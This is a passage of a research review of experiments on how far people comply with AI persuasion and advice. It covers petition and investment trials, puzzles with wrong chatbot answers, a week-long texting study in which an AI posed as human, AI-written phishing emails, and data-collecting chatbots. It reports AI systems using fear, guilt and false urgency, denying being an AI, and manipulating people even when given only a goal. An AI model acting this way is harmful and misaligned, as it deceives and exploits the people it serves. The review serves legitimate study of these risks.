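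People from the donation trial received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months after their chat. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave, so one conversation doesn't seem to turn people into regular donors. A fading effect matters less for a signature or a gift than for an opinion, because a campaign needs the person to be persuaded only until they sign or give. It would matter more for acts that people can reverse, such as a monthly donation.

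### Policy, investment and health

The third set of trials used a tougher comparison. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Each participant either considered a public policy or chose between two investment funds or two food supplements.

The control group turned over the information cards described earlier, which argued for one side. For the investment task, three cards praised the favoured fund and three criticised its rival. Everyone else talked with the AI for at least five exchanges. The AI also favoured one side and did not disclose this goal. For half of these participants, it had instructions to use manipulative tactics. For the other half, it had its goal but also instructions not to invent information or deceive anyone.

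Afterwards, participants could take one action that cost nothing and another that put part of their bonus at stake. The rates below come from the raw counts.

| Act | Cards | AI given only a goal | AI told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a petition | 33.6% | 38.8% | 40.3% |
| Donate to a campaign group | 12.1% | 14.6% | 14.7% |
| Ask to see a financial adviser | 17.0% | 19.2% | 19.7% |
| Stake a bonus on their investment plan | 52.1% | 59.9% | 62.3% |
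| Ask to see a health adviser | 20.4% | 21.1% | 21.4% |
| Give up bonus money to try a supplement | 9.7% | 9.9% | 11.0% |

Only the effects on petition signing and investment were statistically significant. Compared with the cards, the manipulative AI raised petition signing by about 7 points (95% interval 3 to 11) and investment by about 10 (6 to 14).

The 7-point gain is much smaller than the 20-point gain in the second British petition study, but it doesn't show that Gemini is less persuasive, because the control group had already read six arguments for one side. The petitions also worked differently. In the Gemini study they were anonymous, and each person saw the version that matched their final opinion. A signature counted only if it was on the AI's side, so the AI could gain signatures by changing people's minds as well as by motivating existing supporters.

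#### Why the three subjects differed

Here too, the AI influenced beliefs more than actions. When an AI instructed to manipulate argued against a participant's first choice of fund, 65% switched to the other one, compared with 35% after reading the cards. That 30-point effect was on a hypothetical portfolio. The effect on staking a real bonus was 10 points, and the effect on asking for an adviser was under 3 points and could be due to chance.

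Akbulut and colleagues concluded that AI manipulation was most effective in finance and least effective in health. This is true when the AI is compared with the cards, but the cards varied greatly in strength. Another measure is the share of participants who moved at least halfway from their first opinion to complete agreement, among those who began neutral or already leaning the AI's way.

| Subject | Cards | AI told to manipulate |
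|---|---|---|
| Policy | 47% | 56% |
| Finance | 17% | 49% |
| Health | 58% | 59% |

The AI strengthened people's views slightly more often in health than in finance. Compared with the cards, however, its effect looks very large in finance, where the cards did little, and negligible in health, where they did well. The health cards were presented as reviews by other users, with lines about falling asleep in 15 minutes, whereas the finance cards summarised analysts' views. Personal stories may be harder for a chatbot to beat. The small effect in health is therefore little evidence that a company's AI is safe to offer health advice.

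In the health trials, the AI without instructions to manipulate strengthened people's views 50% of the time, less often than the cards did. Participants rated this version 2.8 out of 5 on average for being knowledgeable, compared with 4.3 in the policy trials, and found it repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suspect that Gemini's safety training on health made it stick closely to the information it had been given.

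The acts also differed in what people could gain or lose. A participant who staked a bonus on an investment plan might double it. British and American participants could lose no more than half, while the Indian instructions warned that people could lose part or all of it. A donor could only lose money, so it isn't surprising that more than half of the control group invested while only 12% donated. It is easier for an AI to persuade people to do something they might want to do anyway.

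In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), one product in five was sponsored, so shoppers choosing at random would have picked a sponsored product 20% of the time. When a chatbot merely listed sponsored products first, 26.8% of people chose one. When it actively promoted them, 55.5% did, even though labels identified the sponsored products. This gain of nearly 29 points is larger than any of the petition effects, but shoppers had to pick a product anyway, so the chatbot only had to redirect their choice rather than make them want to act.

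### Whether manipulative tactics helped

Akbulut and colleagues used another AI model to check Gemini's replies in the policy trials for eight manipulative tactics. These included appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency, social pressure, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3% of replies when Gemini was instructed to manipulate people, and in 8.8% when it was given only a goal.

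The second figure matters for safety because it shows that an AI can become manipulative when it is given only a side to argue for. Both figures are approximate because the AI that did the checking was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on a set of difficult ones, where people also often disagreed with one another.

When the AI sent more than three times as many manipulative replies, 40.3% of people signed, compared with 38.8% otherwise. The difference was 1.6 points, with an interval from about −2 to 5, so the tactics could have slightly increased or slightly reduced signing. Since the researchers assigned the instructions at random, this is fairly good evidence that the tactics were not a major cause of signing.

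Manipulative tactics may have mattered more in the health and finance trials. When the AI opposed people's first preference among supplements, 55% switched if it had instructions to manipulate them, compared with 41% if it did not. In finance, the AI with those instructions was better at strengthening existing preferences, but not at reversing them. The researchers did not count tactics in either subject, so the advantage might have come from the tactics or from another effect of the instructions, such as making the AI less repetitive.

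Conversations in which the AI appealed to fear or guilt were less likely to end in agreement, while those in which it cast doubt on other sources or disparaged a group of people were more likely to. These are only correlations, and people's responses may have influenced which tactics the AI used. For example, if an AI appeals to guilt only after someone has refused twice, appeals to guilt would be correlated with refusal even if they made agreement more likely.

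Developers can count a model's manipulative replies before release but can't easily measure their effect on people. The count would be a poor substitute for measuring the effect, because it did not reliably predict it in these trials. Simulated conversations would also be a poor substitute. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced the participants with AI models playing users, the rates of manipulative replies more than doubled, to 64.5% and 22.3%.

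### Differences between countries

Akbulut and colleagues compared the three countries on four outcomes in each subject. India differed significantly from the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The British and American results differed in only 5 of 12, but those 5 included all three acts that involved money.

Indian participants were more likely to sign, donate, ask for a health adviser or pay for a supplement, even though their opinions on policy and health were less likely to become stronger, so opinions would again have predicted action poorly.

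The comparisons pooled the different conditions, so they show how often people acted, not how much more often they acted because of the AI. They therefore don't show that AI has more influence over people in India. Indian participants may have been readier to sign and donate whatever they had read. They also considered different policies and had bonuses in rupees, which may have been worth more or less to them than £3 was to a British participant. Testing whether the AI's influence varied would require subtracting each country's control rate from its AI rate and comparing the differences.

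## Experiments in which the AI's advice can be wrong or dishonest

The trials above could measure only whether people did what the AI asked, because there is no correct answer to whether someone should sign a petition about trees. When a question does have a correct answer, researchers can also vary whether the advice is right. Wrong advice is the sharper test of compliance, because people who follow correct advice may simply have agreed with it. For example, a driver who follows her satnav into a field is relying on it, whereas she might have turned into her own street without it.

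In experiments with puzzles and factual questions, people who saw an AI's wrong answer usually adopted it, and access to the AI made them more confident. Advice to lie for money had a smaller effect, and advice had no detectable effect in a trial about charitable giving.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments at the University of Pennsylvania with puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test. Each puzzle has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents, because with a 10-cent ball the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

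In the first experiment, 121 people solved seven puzzles alone, and another 238 could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some randomly chosen puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. Nobody had to consult it or accept what it said.

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
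| Consulted the chatbot | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| Followed its answer, if they consulted it | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Consulted it and followed its answer, out of all puzzles | About 50% | About 42% |
| Solved the puzzle | 71.0% | 31.5% |

The 92.7% and 79.8% rates cover only the puzzles on which people chose to consult the chatbot, about half of the total. People who ask for help are probably more likely to be stuck or to trust the helper, so these rates may not apply to advice people didn't ask for.

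Even the 79.8% includes some mere agreement, because many people would have given the chatbot's wrong answer anyway. A better measure of its influence is the fall in accuracy, from 45.8% for people working alone to 31.5% when the chatbot was wrong, or 14 percentage points across all puzzles. If the chatbot affected only the people who consulted it, accuracy fell by about 27 points on the puzzles where they did so. So for every 100 wrong answers people got from the chatbot, they followed about 80, and in about 27 of those cases they would otherwise have been right.

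Right answers from the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 points, more than wrong answers lowered it. People were therefore slightly more accurate on average with the chatbot, even though it was wrong about half the time, but it also left them overconfident. Average confidence was 77% with the chatbot and 65% without it, and was not significantly lower among people who had received more wrong answers.

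Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They argue that AI has become a third system of human thought. Wharton Executive Education (2026), at the university's business school, describes this system as being as influential as intuition and deliberation. The data don't show how much scrutiny people applied, because the researchers recorded their answers but not how hard they thought about them. Someone who read the chatbot's explanation carefully and missed the flaw would also count as having surrendered.

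As with these puzzles, the gap between following right and wrong advice was small in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where participants worked with an AI that was right three quarters of the time. They followed about 72% of its correct advice and 61% of its incorrect advice. In every 100 decisions, they rejected about 21 correct recommendations and 10 wrong ones, so a warning that only made them more sceptical could easily have done more harm than good.

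#### Time pressure, rewards and personal traits

Shaw and Nave's second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per puzzle. Those who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers 72% of the time, compared with 75% without a time limit. The robot experiments described earlier did not settle whether people follow machines in emergencies because they are in a hurry. This result gives that idea little support, though a countdown on a screen is much less frightening than an emergency.

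Time pressure did make wrong advice harder to correct. In Shaw and Nave's three experiments combined, people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer and solved the puzzle only 6% of the time, compared with 20% overall. More of them rejected the chatbot's answer and then made a different mistake. The odds of following the chatbot rather than correcting it were about three times as high under time pressure, but the interval was very wide (1.03 to 9.88).

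In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. When they asked the AI for an answer and it was wrong, they followed it 58% of the time, compared with 80% in the control group. They followed right answers slightly more often than the control group did (92% against 88%), so they had become more selective rather than generally more suspicious.

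Because the same people got both the money and the feedback, the experiment can't show which of them helped. Feedback may have mattered more, since people quickly learned from it that the chatbot was unreliable. Outside the experiment, someone who asks a chatbot about a tax form may not find out for a year that its answer was wrong.

The rewards and feedback didn't remove the damage from wrong advice either. People who received them solved 64% of puzzles when the chatbot was unavailable and 46% when it was wrong, a gap of about 19 points. In the control group the gap was about 12 points (42% against 31%). The difference between these gaps could be due to chance, but there is no sign that wrong advice lowered scores less in the group with rewards and feedback. That group did better than the control group with wrong advice mainly because it did better in general.

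People who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow wrong answers. Those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed thinking hard, were less likely to do so. The trust result is difficult to interpret because participants filled in the questionnaire after the puzzles, and relying on the chatbot may have led them to report trusting it. Intelligence may have helped because people who could solve a puzzle alone had an answer to compare with the chatbot's.

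### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI changes how often people decline to answer a hard question. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose these details because people rarely write about them online, and the AI they used got them wrong almost every time.

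In one experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined only 3%. The result was similar when the AI's answer appeared automatically (35% without the AI and 1% with it).

Across the experiments, people who earned nothing for accuracy got 27.5% of the questions right without the AI and 9.2% with it. They gave more answers in total with the AI but fewer correct ones, so it must have displaced correct answers as well as led them to answer questions they would have skipped. When the researchers asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, the average was 30 without the AI and 76 with it.

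Financial incentives helped a little. In one experiment, participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and were reminded of this before each question. On average, they consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 without the incentives, and their accuracy rose from 11% to 16%. They declined to answer 8% of the time, still far below the 41% among people who had the same incentives but no AI.

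Marcoccia and colleagues point out that this deference contrasts with older research, in which people typically moved only about a third of the way towards someone else's advice. But people in that research had usually committed to their own estimate first. Someone who has no idea what colour the uniform was has no earlier answer to defend and prefers any answer to none.

Participants may also have had good reason to rely on the AI, given what they knew. Chatbots answer most film trivia correctly, and nobody told participants that these questions were exceptions. Newer models often answered them correctly, except for the hardest one. The experiments therefore can't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, but they suggest that people often fail to notice when it is wrong, even about films they could have answered questions on without help.

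### Medical advice

Researchers can't ethically give patients wrong medical advice to see who follows it. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, instead measured people's intentions to follow advice. They collected questions to doctors and the doctors' replies from an online health forum, and had GPT-3, a model now several generations old, answer the same questions. Four physicians judged the accuracy of the AI's answers.

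In one experiment, 96 people each read ten medical questions and answers without knowing who or what had written the answers. They imagined being the patient and rated how likely they would be to follow the advice, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.68 for the doctors' answers, 4.00 for the AI's accurate answers and 3.85 for its less accurate ones. These differences were not statistically significant.

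The score of 3.85 out of 5 measures intentions, not compliance, because nobody in the experiment followed any advice. People often fail to act on their real intentions, and these concerned someone else's illness. The label "low accuracy" also covered answers that most of the physicians marked only as "maybe" accurate, so not all of those answers were wrong. The experiment is more informative about whether people can tell good advice from bad. Participants rated the two kinds of AI answer almost equally and found both easier to understand than the doctors' answers.

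#### How advice gets lost between the chatbot and the user

In a trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues had people talk to chatbots themselves instead of reading finished answers, as in Shekar and colleagues' study. They gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them to work out what was wrong and what to do. Three groups used a chatbot, and a control group used any source they liked. The chatbot users did far worse than the chatbots did alone. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) reports that the chatbot users identified the condition only about a third of the time, and 43% made the right decision about what to do next.

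Some of the loss happens before the chatbot gives any advice. Bean told Riddle that people don't know what to tell the model, whereas doctors are trained to ask about symptoms a patient might not think to mention. Two participants described the same life-threatening condition to a chatbot. One wrote that it was the worst headache they had ever had, and the chatbot told them to go to the emergency room. The other left that out, and the chatbot recommended taking aspirin and staying at home.

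The chatbot can also give poor advice even when it has the relevant details. In a separate study, researchers gave medical scenarios directly to chatbots, which underestimated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. OpenAI objected that this study did not reflect how people use ChatGPT, and that Bean's trial had used an older version. Finally, the user has to understand the reply, pick out the important part and act on it.

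Moderate losses at each step can add up to a large total loss. Suppose 80% of users mention the crucial symptom, the chatbot gives the right advice to 80% of them, and 80% of those people follow it. Only 51% of users would then do the right thing because of the chatbot's advice. A chatbot that asked more questions before answering could recover some of the missing detail, which would help even if people were no more willing to follow its advice.

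The 43% is therefore not a compliance rate either. The person who was told to take aspirin would have failed the test by following the chatbot's advice and passed by ignoring it and going to hospital. To calculate a compliance rate, researchers would have to compare each person's decision with the advice that person received. The trial doesn't contradict the evidence that people readily follow bad medical advice, and some participants may have failed because they followed it.

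### Advice to lie

Advice can be accurate about how to make money and still be dishonest. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), Leib, Köbis and colleagues asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result. A reported one was worth 50p and a reported six £3, though the researchers paid only one participant in ten for the roll. They couldn't tell whether any individual had lied, but they could compare a group's average report with the 3.5 expected from honest reports.

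Before reporting, most participants read a short text that encouraged either honesty or dishonesty. People had written half of the texts, and GPT-J, a small early language model, had generated the rest after training on the human examples. The results below come from participants who knew only that the author was equally likely to be a person or an AI.

| Advice | Average report | Reported a six |
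|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 20.7% |
| Be honest, from an AI | 4.00 | 21.9% |
| Be honest, from a person | 3.92 | 19.3% |
| Be dishonest, from an AI | 4.59 | 32.4% |
| Be dishonest, from a person | 4.58 | 38.9% |

If everyone had been honest, about 16.7% would have reported a six, the roll that paid the most. Assuming everyone who rolled a six said so, about 5% of the others falsely claimed one without any advice, compared with 19% after dishonest advice from the AI and 27% after dishonest advice from a person. The AI's advice therefore led roughly one more person in seven to tell this lie. The difference between the AI and the human advisers could easily be chance.

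Advice to be honest had no detectable effect. One explanation is that dishonest advice gave people an excuse for something they already wanted to do, whereas following honest advice meant giving up money. Participants who had read dishonest advice rated lying as more justifiable and more common than those who had read honest advice. But they still took most of the responsibility themselves. On a scale from 0 (entirely their own responsibility) to 100 (entirely the adviser's), the average was 28 when they knew the adviser was an AI and 27 when they knew it was a person. Telling people that the advice came from an AI didn't change how much they lied.

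Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, reanalysed the original data and confirmed the main results, which also held under other statistical methods. Their reanalysis makes an error in the original analysis unlikely, but it included no new experiment, so it can't show whether other people would respond the same way or whether a current chatbot that could argue back would have a larger effect.

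People may cheat much more when they can have a machine report for them. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* describes experiments in which 95% of participants were honest when they reported a result themselves. When they could instead set a goal for a machine that would report for them, over 84% were dishonest. The 84% isn't a compliance rate, because participants were giving the machine instructions, not following its advice. But it suggests that many people who turn down an AI's advice to lie would still let an AI lie for them.

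### AI advice, human advice and no advice

The die-rolling texts were fixed, so neither kind of adviser could respond to objections. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared live advisers. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some did not discuss it with anyone.

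The AI wrote about eight times as many words as the human advisers, and participants rated it as much more trustworthy and convincing. Yet the average donation was £25.80 after AI advice, £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The interval for the difference between AI advice and no advice runs from about £10 less to £1 more, so the AI could have made people somewhat less generous but is unlikely to have made them much more generous.

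The AI's instructions may explain why this result differs from that of the fundraising trial described earlier, in which an AI increased donations far more than professional canvassers did. The researchers in that trial told the AI to persuade people to give, whereas Maier and colleagues told theirs only that someone would ask for advice about a donation. Their AI affirmed what the participant was doing in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers, and almost never challenged anyone.

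The amounts the AI suggested also seem to have depended on the person it was talking to. When the researchers asked the model directly how much to donate, it chose the full £97 in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. If someone plans to give £30, hears from the AI that £30 is a fine amount, and then gives £30, they have followed its advice without being influenced by it. A compliance rate for this trial could therefore be very high even if the treatment effect were zero.

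Only 64% of the people with a human adviser believed that they were talking to a human, which weakens the human comparison. The donation results were the same when the researchers looked only at those who believed this. The human advisers were also ordinary participants, so the trial provides little evidence about how the AI would compare with a financial adviser or a trusted friend.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

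Before chatbots became common, researchers disagreed about whether people were too reluctant to use advice from machines. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey described "algorithm aversion", in which people become less willing to use an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore found that people often preferred an algorithm's judgement to a person's, which they called "algorithm appreciation".

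Differences between tasks seem to explain much of the conflict. The meta-analysis *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covered more than 160 studies and over 80,000 people, according to MIT Sloan. For each study, coders rated how capable AI seemed at the task and how much the task called for treating someone as an individual. People tended to prefer AI when it seemed more capable than a human and the task didn't need a personal approach, as in forecasting sales. In MIT's *How we really judge AI*, Jackson Lu, one of the researchers, says people are averse to AI if either condition is missing.

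Number puzzles and film trivia meet both conditions, so it isn't surprising that people deferred to AI on them. Medical questions often don't meet the second. In another experiment by Shekar and colleagues, people trusted the AI's accurate answers more when they were labeled as a doctor's. This is consistent with a preference for human doctors, even though people who saw no label liked the AI's answers at least as much as doctors' answers.

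Another meta-analysis, by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), combined 440 results from two decades of consumer experiments. It found a slight aversion to AI on average, about a fifth of a standard deviation, which varied with the subject and with what researchers called the AI. Zehnle and colleagues also argue that this aversion is changing quickly and often results from how researchers study it, so a twenty-year average may be a poor guide to how people respond to current chatbots.

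Seeing a machine fail does not always put people off, either. The students in the evacuation experiments followed robots that had already lost their way. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people who received the rewards and feedback that repeatedly exposed the chatbot's mistakes followed more of its right answers than the control group did. If they had been averse to anything that makes mistakes, they would have followed fewer. One possible reason for the difference is that the chatbot explained its answers, which let people judge each one separately instead of trusting or rejecting the chatbot as a whole.

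## Fraud tests, and experiments on disclosure and warnings

In most of the experiments above, people knew they were getting advice or arguments from an AI. A fraudster would hide both the AI and its purpose. Researchers can't defraud people of their savings, so they measure smaller acts that could come earlier in a fraud, such as installing an app, clicking a link or giving personal details. AI systems have persuaded many people to do these things, though the rates vary widely. Telling people that they are talking to an AI has had opposite effects in different experiments. Warning them during the conversation that the AI is manipulating them reduced its influence on choices in one trial and on beliefs in another.

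### A week of texting with a hidden AI

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer spends weeks befriending or courting someone by text and then steers them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked in these operations, most of them trafficking victims, and then tested whether an AI could do the befriending.

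The study's 22 participants, mostly from a university community, texted with two partners for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. The researchers said the study was about how people form relationships online, and the participants believed both partners were human. One was an AI instructed to deny being an AI. On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI succeeded with 46% of participants and the human with 18%.

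These percentages represent ten people for the AI and four for the human, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 27% to 65% and 7% to 39%. Every participant had both partners, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who complied with the human also complied with the AI, six people complied only with the AI and nobody complied only with the human. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If nobody installed both, the split would be ten to four, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about 18% of the time. Gressel and colleagues call the AI's compliance rate significantly higher but report no test of the difference. Their evidence that participants trusted the AI more is stronger (p = 0.007).

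The two partners also recommended different apps, the human a puzzle app and the AI a productivity app, and each gave a different pretext. Some participants may have had more use for one app than the other, and the researchers could have controlled for this by swapping the apps for half of the participants.

The human partners were beginners from the lead researcher's university who had six hours of training and did the texting as part of their normal jobs. Real scammers may have months of practice, and many work under threat of violence. Gressel and colleagues therefore regard the human rate as a conservative estimate of what a criminal group achieves. The study shows that an AI can probably beat novices at this task, but an experienced scammer might have matched it.

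Participants typically sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI. Part of its advantage may therefore have been that it was always available and always seemed interested. One participant described its company as "almost addictive". Whether the AI succeeded through skill or patience would make no difference to a criminal, but it matters when using the result to compare AI and human persuaders.

Of the 32 people who started the study, ten withdrew, which Gressel and colleagues attribute to time and lack of interest. If those ten are counted as not complying, the rates fall to 31% and 13%. The ratio between the two partners' rates stays the same because both rates are calculated over the same people.

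The 46% is hard to apply to real fraud, mainly because the request was easy and seemed safe. Installing a free app takes a minute, and participants knew they were in a university study, which was unlikely to let a partner recommend something dangerous. The interviews also suggest that the AI did only part of a scam operation's work. In these operations, low-level workers build trust and then hand the victim to a senior colleague, who gets the money. The workers also drop people who reply rarely or seem sceptical, whereas the researchers asked participants to keep talking. So the 46% does not measure the share of strangers who would fall for such a scam or the share of its victims who would pay.

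Several participants had doubts about their AI partner during the week, but nearly all of them decided that it was human. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly said which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. It is also much easier to identify which of two partners is an AI than to notice, without being told, that one of them is. Asking the partner would not have helped, since three companies' models, given the study's instructions, denied being an AI in all 300 tests.

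### Clicking on a link

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into opening a link or giving up a password. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 101 people to receive one of four kinds of email. The participants, recruited mostly through universities, had signed up to receive what they thought would be targeted marketing. A year later, Reuters worked with Heiding to test nine AI-written emails on 108 older Americans, and described the test in *We set out to craft a phishing scam*.

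| Emails | Recipients | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, slightly adapted (2024) | About 25 | 12% |
| Written by human experts (2024) | About 25 | 54% |
| Written by an AI (2024) | About 25 | 54% |
| Written by an AI, checked by a person (2024) | About 25 | 56% |
| Written by AI chatbots, older recipients (2025) | 108 | About 11% |

The 2024 experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because current models are far more capable. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), the journal version, reports the same click rates.

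Heiding and colleagues describe the AI's emails as 350% better than the control group's spam, a relative increase from 12% to 54%. But the human experts' emails did just as well compared with the same spam, so the 42-point gap measures the advantage of a relevant, well-written email over a poor one. Comparing the AI with the experts is more informative about AI, but with about 25 people in each group, a difference of 20 points in either direction could easily have gone undetected.

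Only 60 of the 101 participants claimed their gift card or clicked after signing up, and the researchers suggest that the others may not have read their email. If so, the click rate was higher among people who saw the message. That rate can't be calculated by dividing the roughly 45 clicks by 60, because the 60 include everyone who clicked but leave out people who read the email, ignored it and forgot to claim their gift card.

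The older volunteers came from a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California, according to International Finance. About 12 of the 108 clicked, with a confidence interval of roughly 6% to 18%. Five of the nine emails drew clicks: two written by Meta AI, two by Grok and one by Claude. Nobody clicked on the emails written by ChatGPT or DeepSeek. These results don't justify ranking the chatbots, because with only about a dozen people clicking across nine emails, the differences could be due to chance.

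The gap between 54% and 11% also doesn't show that older people are more careful than students, because the emails differed and members of a computer club may be unusually alert to scams. The Reuters test can't show whether AI made the emails more effective, because it had no group that received emails written by people.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) has since tested AI-written emails in a much larger field experiment, with about 7,700 people. According to Fame Systems' *AI Spear Phishing Tested* (2026), they were employees of a German university, and personalising the emails nearly tripled the success rate. That is again a relative figure, so it doesn't show how many more people fell for the personalised emails.

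#### Why a click is not a loss

In the 2024 experiment, the link led to a survey. In a real attack, it might lead to a fake login page, where the victim would still have to enter a password. The criminal would then have to get past any further security checks and find something worth taking. Some people who click may only be curious and go no further. For example, if 54 out of 100 people clicked, a tenth of them entered a password, and half of those passwords led to a theft, fewer than three people would lose anything.

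The fraud could be profitable even if few recipients lost money. Heiding and colleagues estimate that the AI's emails cost about four cents each, while a person needed about 34 minutes to research and write one. At that price, 1,000 emails cost $40, so a criminal who took $500 from a single recipient would make a profit. Criminals can therefore benefit from AI even if it is no more persuasive than they are.

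Defenders can also try to keep a click from leading to a loss. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind the larger experiment, advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts and to take steps in advance to limit the damage.

### Giving away personal details

A chatbot can also collect information by asking for it. In *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots and told them only that the study was about their experience of using it. Three of the chatbots were ordinary. Each of the other nine tried to collect personal details by asking openly, giving useful answers before asking, or offering sympathy and reassurance.

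More than 90% of the people who talked to the data-collecting chatbots disclosed something personal. The ordinary chatbots collected very little, but they rarely asked for anything, so this difference mostly shows the effect of asking. A form that invited people to share personal details in return for a more personalised chat is a more useful comparison. Only 24% entered anything in the form and 6% answered every question, while over 80% of those who talked to the data-collecting chatbots responded to every request.

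People may find it easier to leave a box empty than to ignore a question in a conversation. The face-to-face experiments described earlier suggested that people comply partly because refusing is awkward, and it may also feel somewhat awkward to refuse a chatbot that has just been helpful. The form was also explicitly voluntary, which could explain part of the gap.

The 90% covers disclosures of very different importance. People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, and less often mentioned their health or income. Zhan and colleagues also excluded 30 people who barely interacted with their chatbot. If three quarters of them had been assigned to data-collecting chatbots and had disclosed nothing, including them would lower the rate from 90% to about 85%.

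Zhan and colleagues checked participants' answers against the recruitment company's records and confirmed 40 cases of false details. Of these, 33 involved the chatbots that asked openly or gave useful answers first, and four involved the sympathetic ones. The sympathetic chatbots collected fewer details than the other two kinds, but participants considered them less of a privacy risk and trusted them about as much as the ordinary chatbots. Someone who gives a false name only appears to comply, so counting disclosures exaggerates the success of the other two kinds.

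### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

If hiding the AI helps a fraudster, one remedy is to require AI systems to identify themselves. The best-known evidence that disclosure matters is a 2019 field experiment by Xueming Luo and colleagues, in which a company made sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. A voice bot that did not identify itself sold as much as proficient human sellers did. When the bot said at the start of the call that it was a bot, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers who were told this were curt with the bot and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

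A newer set of experiments, reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), suggests the opposite. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Half the conditions presented the partner as an AI and half as another participant, but an AI wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

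Tomaino attributes this to a belief that an AI can't change its mind. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed in advance. They therefore saw little point in arguing with it, which would make them less likely to think of counterarguments.

Both results can be true because Luo's customers had not asked for a call and could hang up, while Tomaino's participants had agreed to a conversation. Disclosure could make people less willing to listen to an AI and also make those who do listen less likely to argue.

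Suppose a bot calls 100 people without disclosing that it is a bot, and 80 stay on the line and 20 of them buy. When it calls another 100 and does disclose this, 15 stay and 5 of them buy. Disclosure has cut purchases by 75%, yet the share of listeners who buy has risen from 25% to 33%. This rise wouldn't prove that the disclosed bot was more persuasive, because the 15 who stayed may have been the most interested in buying to begin with.

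The outcomes also differed, since a purchase requires spending money and changing one's mind about morning exercise does not. The petition trials showed that an AI's effect on opinions poorly predicts its effect on actions. Customers may also have reacted to a machine making a sales pitch rather than to the machine alone.

The technology and people's experience of it have also changed since 2019, when a customer could reasonably expect a bot to be useless. Luo and colleagues found that disclosure reduced sales less among customers who had used AI before, and far more people have used it now. A company that disclosed a modern AI might therefore lose fewer sales than the company in their study. Knowing that advice came from an AI made no detectable difference in the die-rolling experiment described earlier, where people could not walk away from the advice but also had no reason to argue with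 it.

People who know they are talking to an AI may still not know what it is trying to achieve. In the shopping experiment with sponsored products, everyone knew they were using a chatbot. Fewer than one in four noticed that it was steering them, and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce the effect, according to *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026). The paper also cites an experiment in which people who recognised that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted.

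### Warnings during a conversation

A warning can be more specific than a label because it can identify a manipulative message as people read it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested such warnings with an animated dog beside the chat that barked when it detected manipulation.

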